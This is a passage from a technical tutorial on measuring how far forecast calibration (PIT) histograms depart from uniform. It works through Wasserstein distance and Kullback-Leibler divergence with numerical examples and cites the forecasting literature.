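# Measuring how far a calibration histogram departs from uniform: Wasserstein, Kullback-Leibler, Jensen-Shannon and energy distance

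## How a set of forecasts becomes a histogram that should be flat

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a future quantity instead of a single best guess. A weather service may forecast tomorrow's temperature as a bell curve centred on 20 degrees, and a supermarket chain may forecast Tuesday's yoghurt sales as a list of probabilities for selling none, one, two and so on. Roughly speaking, such forecasts are calibrated when outcomes fall where the distributions imply they should, with half below the forecast median and one in ten above the 90th percentile. Statisticians check this with a calibration histogram, which shows where each outcome fell within its own forecast distribution. A calibrated forecaster's histogram is flat apart from chance variation, so its distance from flat can measure miscalibration.

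### One outcome per forecast

A single forecast distribution that covers a thousand observations is easy to check by plotting the observations, laying the forecast curve over them and running a standard test. Retail forecasters rarely have so many observations for one distribution. In *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning*, Wick, Kerzel and colleagues (2020) forecast the sales of each product in each shop on each day. Each forecast has its own mean and variance, and only one sales figure to compare it with.

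A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose a forecast gave a 2% chance to selling nine or more yoghurts, and the shop sold nine. Either the forecast was bad or the day was unusual, and nothing else about that day can show which. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, make the more general point that nobody observes the true distribution, even after the event, and that it may change from one period to the next.

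Putting every outcome on a common scale avoids this problem. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a forecast, F, gives the probability of a value at or below each point x. The forecast's probability integral transform (PIT) value is F(y), where y is the outcome that occurred. It is always between 0 and 1. An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile has a PIT value of 0.9, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) explains.

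Here are three temperature forecasts with quite different shapes and widths:

| Forecast | Outcome | PIT value | Bin, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 20, standard deviation 2 | 23 | 0.933 | tenth |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 4 | 13 | 0.309 | fourth |
| Uniform between 10 and 20 | 16.5 | 0.650 | seventh |

In the first row the outcome is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution has 93.3% of its probability below that point. It makes sense to put the three PIT values in one histogram, but not the three temperatures.

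### Why correct forecasts give uniform PIT values

Suppose a forecast is correct, so that the outcome Y really is a random draw from F, and suppose F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for any u between 0 and 1:

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

The first step applies the inverse of F to both sides of the inequality. The second uses the definition of the CDF. A quantity that is at most u with probability u, for every u from 0 to 1, is uniform on that interval. For the first forecast in the table, the PIT value is at most 0.9 when the temperature is at most 22.56 degrees, which has probability 0.9 if the forecast is correct.

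The result does not depend on F, so a correct forecast of any shape produces a uniformly distributed PIT value. This is why PIT values from thousands of unrelated forecasts can go into one histogram.

Diebold and his co-authors reach the same result through densities, and their approach also covers wrong forecasts. The density of the PIT value at z equals the true density of the outcome divided by the forecast density, both taken at the forecast's z-quantile. For a correct forecast, this ratio is 1 everywhere. Otherwise, the heights of the histogram's bars show the size of the error. In a ten-bin histogram, where each bar should be 0.1, a bar of 0.145 means that outcomes fell in that tenth of the forecasts 1.45 times as often as the forecasts implied.

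The transform dates back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933, according to *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) credits Dawid (1984) with proposing uniform PIT values as a criterion for forecasts and Diebold's group with popularising it. Under the current definition, given in *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), a forecast has "probabilistic calibration" if its PIT value is uniformly distributed on the unit interval. Calibration in this sense guarantees that prediction intervals bounded by forecast quantiles contain the outcome as often as they should, but some wrong forecasts also give a flat histogram.

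Wick and colleagues compare the histogram of PIT values, not the individual forecasts, with the uniform distribution. A good forecast need not be flat. The distribution of demand for a slow-selling product, for example, has a large lump at zero and a long tail, and a correct forecast of it has the same shape.

### Counts need a random draw

In the proof above, we assumed that F is continuous. But sales come in whole numbers, so the CDF of a sales forecast jumps at each one, and F(Y) can take only the few values at the tops of the jumps.

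Wick and colleagues give the example of an item for which zero sales have probability 0.75. If we give one sale probability 0.17 and two sales 0.08, the CDF is 0.75 at zero, 0.92 at one and 1 at two. If we then plot F(y) in ten bins for many such forecasts, all of them correct, three quarters of the values fall in the eighth bin and the rest in the tenth, leaving the other eight empty. A reader would conclude from this histogram that the forecasts were far too low, even though they are correct.

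The remedy is to spread each outcome over the jump that belongs to it. On a day with zero sales, one draws the PIT value at random from [0, 0.75]; with one sale, from [0.75, 0.92]; with two, from [0.92, 1]. The general formula is

Z = F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−))

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of anything strictly below y and U is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. For a count, F(y−) is the CDF at the next lower whole number, or 0 when the count is zero, a detail that *Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer Satellite* (2023) spells out for its satellite counts. Uniformity returns because the probability of each outcome equals the length of its interval. Values from zero-sales days make up 0.75 of the total and spread evenly over a length of 0.75, and the same goes for the other two, so the density is 1 throughout. When F is continuous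 the jump has no height and Z is simply F(y).

Rainfall has the same problem in a milder form, because dry days put a jump at zero in an otherwise continuous distribution. The tutorial *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, written for the Python library scores, imitates this by setting every negative value of a simulated quantity to zero. The forecasts match the true distribution, but when the software ignores the jump, about 19% of the observations fall in the top tenth of the histogram, which looks like a strong tendency to forecast too low. Supplying F(y−) makes the histogram flat.

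Drawing random numbers means that two analysts with the same data get slightly different histograms. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) removes this noise by averaging over all possible draws, and finds that tests based on the averaged version have more power. With averaging, each outcome contributes to every bin its interval covers, in proportion to the overlap. In the example, a day with zero sales adds 0.133 of an observation to each of the first seven bins and 0.067 to the eighth. For a retailer with many thousands of sales records, the difference between drawing and averaging is probably too small to matter.

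Many forecasters issue a set of simulated outcomes, which meteorologists call an ensemble, rather than a formula or a table. The PIT value is then the share of simulated values at or below the actual outcome (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026, *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*). With 100 simulated values, it can only be a multiple of 0.01, and every outcome below the smallest simulated value gets exactly 0. This is why the first bar in the scores tutorial is a little high even when the simulations come from the true distribution. *HIMCE* (2026), a paper on filling in missing brain-imaging data, deals with this by drawing at random within each gap between possible PIT values, similar to the method used for counts.

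### What the shape reveals

Bias means that forecasts are placed too high or too low. When they are too high, outcomes fall low within them, so PIT values pile up near 0 and the histogram slopes down from left to right. When they are too low, the histogram slopes up. Dispersion errors are errors in the width of the forecasts. If forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails or beyond, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, outcomes cluster around the middle of the forecasts and the histogram has a central hump.

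The scores tutorial simulates each fault with 10,000 cases. The true distribution is normal with standard deviation 1, the biased forecasters are off by 0.3, and the other two get the standard deviation wrong by a factor of 1.3. The normal CDF gives the share of PIT values that one should expect in the outermost bins:

| Fault | Shape | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 0.3 | slopes down | 16.3% | 5.7% |
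| Too low by 0.3 | slopes up | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Too narrow by a factor of 1.3 | U | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Too wide by a factor of 1.3 | hump | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A flat histogram would have 10% in each bar, so these fairly modest errors change the outer bars by roughly 40% to 60%. In a real example, *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) pools monthly PIT values over the globe and finds that the conventional, physics-based ensemble is too wide, significantly so for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface. The AI models are too narrow, though less markedly, and their departure is significant for surface air temperature.

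A histogram's shape does not always identify what is wrong with the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues write only that U-shaped histograms "often" correspond to forecasts that are too narrow. In one of their theoretical examples, a "mean-biased" forecaster gets the width right but places the forecast one standard deviation too high or too low, at random. The two errors produce histograms that slope in opposite directions, and these combine into a U, with about 20% of the PIT values in each outer tenth.

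### Three histograms made from the same bars

Three artificial examples show how the measures that compare a histogram with a flat one differ in what they respond to. Each example has ten bins and uses the same ten heights, from 0.055 to 0.145 in steps of 0.01, but in a different order. The heights add up to 1, so a flat histogram would have a height of 0.1 in every bin.

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
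|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| U-shaped | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Alternating | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.085 | 0.105 | 0.095 |

Forecasts that are consistently too low would produce the tilted histogram, and the U-shaped one suggests forecasts that are too narrow. The alternating histogram matches neither a simple bias nor a simple error of width. Each successive pair of its bins (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) holds 0.2 of the PIT values, so it would be flat with five bins instead of ten.

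*On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) finds a similar effect in practice, in wind-speed distributions that a statistical method derives from the single-valued forecasts of an AI weather model. In fine bins, the PIT values cluster near simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 3/4. The coarser bins common in the literature largely hide these spikes. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate, which is sensible for finding bias and errors in width but could miss a pattern this fine.

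The three histograms have different consequences for someone who uses the forecasts. The eight middle bins show how often an 80% prediction interval, running from the 10th to the 90th percentile, contained the outcome. It did so 72% of the time for the U-shaped histogram and 76% for the alternating one. The tilted histogram's forecasts are plainly biased, but the surplus in its top bin makes up for the shortfall in the bottom one, which keeps the coverage at exactly 80%. A measure that depends only on the heights of the bars, not their positions, gives all three histograms the same value.

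Whether chance could plausibly explain bars like these depends on the number of forecasts. With 1,000 correct and independent forecasts, each bin would hold about 100 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so bars of 55 and 145 are far outside what chance would produce. With 100 forecasts, the same relative heights would lie within one and a half standard deviations of flat. Diebold and colleagues use the same binomial calculation to draw confidence limits on their histograms.

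### Why reduce the histogram to one number

A person can judge a few histograms by eye, but comparing many requires a number for each. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, test several kinds of neural network on 57 datasets and need such a number to say which methods are better calibrated and by how much. A retailer who retrains a model every week also needs one to notice whether calibration is getting worse. *SimCast-S2S* (2026), which describes a model for forecasting rainfall weeks ahead, uses a chi-squared distance, calculated from the differences between the observed count in each bin and the count expected if the histogram were flat.

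A single number for the distance from uniform doesn't record the histogram's shape. *TORNADO* (2026), on forecasting simulated fluid flows, compares several methods, two of which have similar calibration errors even though one has a bell-shaped histogram and needs narrower forecasts, while the other has a U-shaped histogram and needs wider ones. Diebold's group noted a related problem with formal tests of uniformity, which can reject a set of forecasts without showing why. They preferred to look at the histogram first and use tests as a supplement, which still seems the right order. The mean and variance of the PIT values, which the scores library also computes, restore some of the lost information. Under calibration they are 1/2 and 1/12; a mean above 1/2 points to forecasts that are too low, and a variance above 1/12 to forecasts that are too narrow.

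Wick and colleagues want a score that equals 1 when the histogram is flat and never falls below 0, and they name four measures of distance that it could use. The first Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance (EMD), is the smallest average distance that probability must move to make the histogram flat. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or information radius, is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. The energy distance, for distributions on a line, is twice the integrated squared difference between their CDFs. Wick and colleagues choose the Wasserstein distance because they consider it more sensitive to small deviations than the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences.

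## Wasserstein distance: how far probability must be moved

The first Wasserstein distance, W1, is the least work needed to level the calibration histogram by moving probability from bins that hold too much to bins that hold too little. Work here is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, summed over all moves. Because the bars add up to 1, the total work equals the average distance moved per unit of probability.

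Kantorovich (1942), in *On the Translocation of Masses*, defined the "minimal translocation work" between two distributions of mass and suggested using it as a metric. One of his practical examples was levelling a piece of land, given the cost of carrying a cubic metre of earth between any two places. The name "earth mover's distance" came much later. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, used the measure to search image collections by colour and texture, and credit the name to a suggestion by Stolfi. The more common name, "Wasserstein distance", is harder to justify. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, reprint a note by Cédric Villani, who points out that several people discovered the distance independently and that its explicit definition is hard to find in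 Wasserstein's own work.

### The cheapest transport plan

A transport plan lists how much probability goes from each place to each other place. Mathematically, it is a joint distribution of two quantities, a starting point X and a destination Y, as Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, explains. X must follow the distribution P that one starts with, and Y must follow the target Q. A plan may split the contents of one bin among several destinations. The distance is the smallest average journey that any plan allows:

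W1(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|

Suppose a ten-bin histogram is flat except that the first bin has 0.05 too little probability and the tenth has 0.05 too much. Moving the surplus directly from the tenth bin to the first takes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 units of work. Moving 0.05 from the tenth bin to the ninth, 0.05 from the ninth to the eighth, and so on to the first takes the same total work, because each of the nine loads travels 0.1. Several plans may therefore require the least work, as Kantorovich noted. A plan takes more work than necessary only when loads pass each other in opposite directions.

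### Why the cost is an area

On a line, nobody has to search through the plans. In the tilted histogram from the previous section, the first three bins hold 0.055 + 0.065 + 0.075 = 0.195 of the probability, and a flat histogram would have 0.3 there. Under any plan, then, at least 0.105 has to cross the point 0.3 from right to left. The same reasoning works at every other point t, where the amount that must cross is at least the difference between the two CDFs. A load that travels from x to y crosses every point in between, so one can find the total distance travelled by adding up the crossings over all points. For a distribution P on [0,1] and the uniform distribution U, whose CDF is F_U(t) = t, no plan can therefore cost less than

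∫₀¹ |F_P(t) − t| dt

This is the area between the two CDFs. The last step of Wu's proof is to find a plan whose total, probability times distance moved, is no greater than this area. The plan matches probability by rank, sending the lowest 1% of P to the lowest 1% of U, the next 1% to the next 1%, and so on. All the probability that crosses any point then moves in the same direction, and the amount crossing equals the difference between the CDFs at that point, so W1 equals the area.

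*Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) illustrates the result for CDFs that rise in steps. The area between them divides into rectangles, one for each load of probability. A rectangle's height is the amount of probability in the load, and its width is the distance the load moves. Engineers call the total area the area metric.

Matching by rank also gives a formula that needs no CDFs. If Q_P(u) is the u-quantile of P, then

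W1 = ∫₀¹ |Q_P(u) − u| du

With n PIT values, one sorts them and compares the smallest with 1/(2n), the next with 3/(2n), and in general the i-th with (i − ½)/n. The average gap is approximately W1. The three temperature forecasts in the previous section had PIT values of 0.309, 0.650 and 0.933. The evenly spaced targets are 0.167, 0.5 and 0.833, the gaps are 0.142, 0.150 and 0.100, and their average is 0.131. The exact area is 0.136. It is slightly larger because each value has to spread over a third of the interval instead of moving to a single point. This discrepancy is never more than 1/(4n), so it hardly matters with a thousand forecasts. (Three forecasts are of course far too few to judge calibration by.)

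W1 therefore does not require a histogram. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, calculate the area from the CDF of 50,000 simulated values and double it, which gives a measure between 0 and 1. But forecasters often draw a histogram anyway, and then summing over its bins is convenient.

### The histogram formula

For a histogram with N equal bins, Wick and colleagues define the distance as

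EMD = (1/N) × Σ |F_P(x_k) − F_U(x_k)|

where the sum runs over the bins k = 1 to N. Each term is the height of the gap between the CDFs in one bin, and 1/N is the width of the bin, so the formula approximates the area by a row of rectangles.

The easiest version to calculate by hand takes the CDFs at the right-hand edge of each bin. There, F_P is the running total of the bar heights and F_U is k/N. One subtracts 1/N from every bar, keeps a running total of the differences, drops the minus signs and averages. For the tilted histogram:

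| Bin | Height | Height − 0.1 | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 0.065 | −0.035 | −0.080 |
| 3 | 0.075 | −0.025 | −0.105 |
| 4 | 0.085 | −0.015 | −0.120 |
| 5 | 0.095 | −0.005 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 0.005 | −0.120 |
| 7 | 0.115 | 0.015 | −0.105 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.025 | −0.080 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.035 | −0.045 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.045 | 0 |

The absolute values of the running differences add up to 0.825, and dividing by 10 gives W1 = 0.0825. Each absolute value is the amount of probability that must cross the corresponding bin edge. The largest amount is 0.125, which must cross the middle of the histogram from the upper half to the lower half. The last running difference is always 0 because both distributions sum to 1.

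Wick and colleagues define x_k as the average value in bin k, which puts it in the middle of the bin instead of at the edge. Computing F_P there requires assuming that half of the bin's contents lie below the middle. Each difference is then the average of the running differences at the bin's two edges. For the tilted histogram, the differences at the middles are −0.0225, −0.0625 and so on, and their absolute values also average 0.0825.

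Mixing the two conventions causes errors. If a programmer takes the running total of the bars, which belongs to the bin's right-hand edge, and subtracts the bin's midpoint, every term will be off by half a bin width. With ten bins, a perfectly flat histogram would then appear to be 0.05 from flat.

Averaging the absolute running difference at the bin edges and at the bin middles gives different results when the difference changes sign inside a bin. For the U-shaped histogram, the running differences at the edges are 0.045, 0.070, 0.075, 0.060, 0.025, −0.020, −0.045, −0.050, −0.035 and 0, and their average absolute value is 0.0425. This is slightly too high because the difference falls from 0.025 to −0.020 in the sixth bin, so the CDFs cross and the area between them there consists of two small triangles. If the difference goes from a to −b within a bin, the edge formula overstates the area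 by ab/(a + b) times the bin width, here 0.0011. The exact area is 0.0414. The average at the middles is 0.0405, which is slightly too low because the two CDFs almost meet in the middle of the sixth bin.

W1 is not difficult to calculate exactly. According to *Non-negativity and zero isolation for generalized mixtures of densities* (2023), W1 for mixtures of normal distributions reduces to a simple sum once the CDFs' crossing points are known. If probability is spread evenly within each bin of a histogram, the CDF difference is a straight line within each bin, so linear interpolation gives any crossing point.

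The edge formula is exact for a slightly different problem, in which the contents of every bin sit at its centre in both the observed histogram and the flat one. Probability then moves only in whole bin widths. Rubner and colleagues list this sum of cumulative differences, without the division by N, as the "match distance", an older measure for one-dimensional histograms that is a special case of theirs. The versions differ by about 0.001 in this example, which is too little to affect most comparisons, but it makes sense to use the same version throughout.

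### Two shortcuts

For the two most common faults, bias and errors of width, W1 reduces to a simple average of the PIT values.

Consider bias first. The mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area above its CDF, so

mean PIT − 1/2 = ∫₀¹ (t − F_P(t)) dt

This is the same area as before except that positive and negative parts can cancel. If F_P never rises above the diagonal, as happens when forecasts are consistently too low, nothing cancels. The same is true if it never falls below. In either case, all the probability moves in one direction and

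W1 = |mean PIT − 1/2|

De Angelis and Gray prove this for any two distributions where one has the higher value at every quantile. The tilted histogram has a mean PIT value of 0.5825, and subtracting the uniform mean of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.0825 without any running totals.

Forecasts that are too narrow or too wide move probability in opposite directions on the two sides of the histogram, so the mean PIT may stay at 1/2 even when the forecasts are badly wrong. Folding the histogram in the middle solves this by replacing each PIT value with its distance from the centre, |PIT − 1/2|. Under calibration, this distance is uniform between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. The mean is higher when forecasts are too narrow and lower when they are too wide.

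If the histogram is symmetric, folding it doubles the gap between the CDFs and halves the length over which the gap extends, so the area stays the same. If, in addition, F_P stays on one side of the diagonal throughout each half, the folded probability all moves in one direction. The previous shortcut then applies to it:

W1 = |mean of |PIT − 1/2| − 1/4|

The U-shaped histogram is slightly asymmetric, with a first bar of 0.145 and a last bar of 0.135. Its mean distance from the centre is 0.290, so the shortcut gives 0.040, a little below the exact 0.0414. If we averaged each pair of opposite bars, 0.040 would be exact.

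The shortcuts also make it easy to attach a W1 to the simulated faults in the scores tutorial. When the true distribution is normal with standard deviation 1 and the forecast is too low by b, the mean PIT value is Φ(b/√2), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. When the forecast is too narrow by a factor s, the mean distance from the centre is arctan(s)/π. The results for very large samples are:

| Fault | Average used | Under calibration | W1 |
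|---|---|---|---|
| Too low by 0.3 | mean PIT = 0.584 | 0.5 | 0.084 |
| Too high by 0.3 | mean PIT = 0.416 | 0.5 | 0.084 |
| Too narrow by a factor of 1.3 | mean distance from 1/2 = 0.291 | 0.25 | 0.041 |
| Too wide by a factor of 1.3 | mean distance from 1/2 = 0.209 | 0.25 | 0.041 |

These are close to the values for the tilted and U-shaped histograms. The outer bars where outcomes pile up are almost equally tall for the biased and the narrow forecasts, but W1 is twice as large for the biased forecasts because making their histogram uniform requires moving probability across its whole width. For the narrow forecasts, probability only has to move between the edges and the centre.

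When the conditions do not hold, the shortcuts still give a lower limit on W1. This follows from a formula due to Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which Wu also describes. W1 is the largest possible difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, provided that the function never changes faster than its argument. Both the PIT value and its distance from 1/2 satisfy this condition, so neither average can differ from its calibrated value by more than W1. The limit for the mean, which *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) derives, can be very loose. The mean PIT value of the U-shaped histogram is 0.4875, only 0.0125 from 1/2, but its W1 is more than three times that difference, so an analyst who reports only the mean would miss most of the problem.

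### Properties of the distance

W1 is a metric in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, is zero only for identical distributions, and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from P to Q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. The triangle inequality is useful for monitoring. If last month's histogram was 0.03 from uniform and this month's is 0.02 from last month's, this month's is at most 0.05 from uniform.

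Vissio, Lembo and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking IPCC Model Performance Using the Wasserstein Distance*, give these axioms as one reason for ranking climate models by a Wasserstein distance, along with wanting a single number that depends on the whole distribution. They use the second-order version, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root. Two models that ranked 7th and 10th by their means dropped to 16th and 21st because they got the standard deviations badly wrong.

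Empty bins cause no difficulty because the formula contains no logarithms and no division by bar heights. An empty bin lowers the running total by 1/N. This matters for small samples and severe miscalibration, which can leave bins empty.

The number of bins makes little difference either, at least for smooth faults. Merging the bins of the tilted histogram in pairs gives five bars of 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28, and W1 falls only from 0.0825 to 0.080. More generally, spreading the contents of a bin evenly over it moves them by at most half a bin width on average, so by the triangle inequality the exact area for a histogram is within 1/(2N) of the W1 for the original PIT values. For ten bins this bound is 0.05, more than half of 0.0825, but the error reaches it only if the PIT values sit at the very edges of their bins. Vissio and colleagues, who divide each climate variable into 20 intervals,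 find that their results depend only weakly on the details of the grid, but they warn that a very coarse grid discards much of the information.

The Wasserstein distance is insensitive to the bins because it is insensitive to fine detail, which can be a drawback. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* gives the example of a density 1 + sin(2πkx), which has k waves between 0 and 1 and ranges from 0 to 2 however many waves there are. Its exact distance from uniform is 1/(2πk). With one wave the distance is 0.159, nearly twice that of the tilted histogram, but with ten waves it is only 0.016.

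Finally, W1 has the units of the axis. PIT values are probabilities, so a W1 of 0.0825 means that the average outcome would have to move by 8.25 percentage points of forecast probability. But equal steps in probability are generally unequal steps in the quantity being forecast. In a normal forecast, going from a PIT value of 0.5 to 0.6 takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 takes 1.1 standard deviations, yet both moves add the same amount to W1.

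### Near moves and far moves

The main difference between W1 and measures that compare bar heights is that W1 depends on the bars' positions. In *Estimating Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) needed a way to judge estimates of how quantities like age and income are distributed, reconstructed from answers that users had deliberately randomised. In their example, four ordered values have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. One estimate puts the 0.7 on the second value, and another puts it on the fourth. The sum of absolute differences, the root of the summed squared differences and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are each the same for both estimates. W1 is 0.6 steps for the first estimate and 1.8 for the second, because 0.6 of the probability must move one step in the first case and three in the second.

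The same holds in a calibration histogram. If ten bars start out equal, moving 0.05 of the probability from the fifth bin to the sixth gives a W1 of 0.005, while moving it from the first bin to the tenth gives 0.045. Both moves leave one bar at 0.05 and another at 0.15.

This behaviour is sensible when the bins have a meaningful order and a small displacement is a small mistake. Rubner and colleagues wanted it for images, because two almost identical shades can fall in neighbouring bins, and a measure that compares only matching bins would treat them as entirely different. It usually suits PIT values too. Whether an outcome falls at the 58th or the 62nd percentile of its forecast makes little practical difference, whereas the faults forecasters most often need to find, bias and forecasts that are too wide or too narrow, move a lot of probability a long way.

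Wasserstein distance gives little weight to probability that is only slightly misplaced, which is the wrong behaviour for someone who depends on a particular threshold. Suppose an insurer holds enough capital to cover losses up to the 99th percentile of its forecasts, but losses exceed this level 2% of the time instead of 1%. If the extra 1% comes from the interval between the 98th and 99th percentiles, making the histogram uniform requires moving 0.01 of the probability a distance of 0.01. W1 is then 0.0001, although the insurer runs out of capital twice as often as it planned.

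## Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence: comparing bar heights

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move to make the histogram flat, so it can be tiny even when some bars are much too high or too low. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergences instead compare each bar's height with its height in a flat histogram, and do not depend on the bars' positions.

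Kullback and Leibler introduced the KL divergence to tell two populations apart using data, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. The article also lists "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence" as names for it.

### The entropy that the histogram lacks

Take two histograms, P and Q, with the same K bins and with heights p₁ to p_K and q₁ to q_K that each add up to 1. The KL divergence from P to Q is

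KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the heights, with each bin weighted by its height in P. If Q is the flat histogram U, every q_k is 1/K, and

KL(P‖U) = Σ p_k log(K p_k) = log K − H(P)

where H(P) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of P. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is 0 when one bin holds everything and reaches its maximum, log K, when all the bars are equal. The KL divergence from uniform is therefore the amount by which the histogram's entropy falls short of the maximum.

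Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, writes the general formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the cross-entropy, −Σ p_k log q_k, minus the entropy of P, which explains the name "relative entropy". When Q is uniform, the cross-entropy is log K for any P.

For the tilted histogram, with natural logarithms:

| Bin | Height | Height ÷ 0.1 | Log of ratio | Height × log |
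|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.55 | −0.598 | −0.0329 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.65 | −0.431 | −0.0280 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.75 | −0.288 | −0.0216 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.85 | −0.163 | −0.0138 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.95 | −0.051 | −0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.0051 |
| 7 | 0.115 | 1.15 | 0.140 | 0.0161 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.0279 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.300 | 0.0405 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 1.45 | 0.372 | 0.0539 |

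The last column adds up to 0.0423 nats, or 0.0611 bits with base-2 logarithms. The short bars contribute negative amounts, but the total can never be negative because log x is at most x − 1. Therefore −KL(P‖U) = Σ p_k log(1/(K p_k)) is at most Σ (1/K − p_k), which is 0.

The KL divergence is largest when every PIT value falls in the same bin, where it equals log K for K bins. This maximum is 2.303 nats for ten bins and 2.996 for twenty, so a KL divergence means little unless the number of bins is known. Dividing by log K puts the result between 0 and 1, but the tilted histogram then scores only 0.018, which makes plainly biased forecasts look almost perfect.

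### What a nat is worth to a forecaster

The KL divergence from uniform equals the improvement in the logarithmic score that a forecaster could get by correcting the miscalibration. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the forecast density (or, for counts, the forecast probability) at the actual outcome.

Suppose the tilted histogram shows how often outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution in the long run. The forecaster can then multiply the forecast density by 1.45 in the top tenth, by 1.35 in the next, and so on down to 0.55 in the bottom tenth. The new density still integrates to 1 because each tenth had the same forecast probability and the ten factors average 1. The log density at an outcome in bin k changes by log(K p_k), and outcomes fall in bin k with frequency p_k, so the average gain is Σ p_k log(K p_k), which is KL(P‖U). For the tilted histogram, the gain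 of 0.0423 nats raises the typical (geometric mean) density at the outcome by 4.3%.

*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) uses the continuous version of this relation, with the density of the PIT values in place of the bars. A uniform density on [0,1] has an entropy of 0, the highest possible on that interval, so the KL divergence is minus the entropy of the PIT values.

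Quantile Regularization, which Utpala and Rai proposed in 2020, uses KL divergence as a penalty during training. The network minimises its ordinary loss, the average negative log density at the outcomes, plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the PIT values to uniform. To estimate the divergence without a histogram, the method sorts the PIT values and measures how much of the interval a fixed number of neighbours spans, since values that crowd together indicate a high density. Sorting has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation.

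Dheur and Ben Taieb's own method gives the entropy term the opposite sign from the KL penalty. They train the network on the loss of its recalibrated forecasts, which equals the loss of the original forecasts plus the entropy of their PIT values. Lowering this sum can mean lowering the entropy, which makes the original histogram less flat. They admit that this seems counterintuitive, but the recalibration is part of the model, so only the corrected forecasts need to be good. They compared this training with ordinary training on 57 datasets, following both with a final recalibration on held-out data, and their method gave a lower loss on most of them. Their earlier study found that adjusting forecasts after training generally calibrates them better than adding a penalty during training. The KL penalty is a natural use of the measure, but probably not the best way to get a flat histogram.

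### Two directions, one of them infinite

KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are generally different. From the flat histogram to P, the formula becomes

KL(U‖P) = −(1/K) Σ log(K p_k)

For the tilted histogram this is 0.0447 nats, close to the 0.0423 in the other direction. The gap becomes much wider when a bar is very short. Suppose one bar in ten has height h and the other nine share the rest equally:

| Height of the short bar | KL from histogram to uniform | KL from uniform to histogram |
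|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| 0.000001 | 0.105 | 1.056 |
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

An empty bin adds nothing to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the histogram to uniform, because p log p goes to 0 as the bin's height p does. The divergence from uniform to the histogram is infinite if any bin is empty, because every bin has a weight of 1/K and the logarithm of an empty bin's height is minus infinity.

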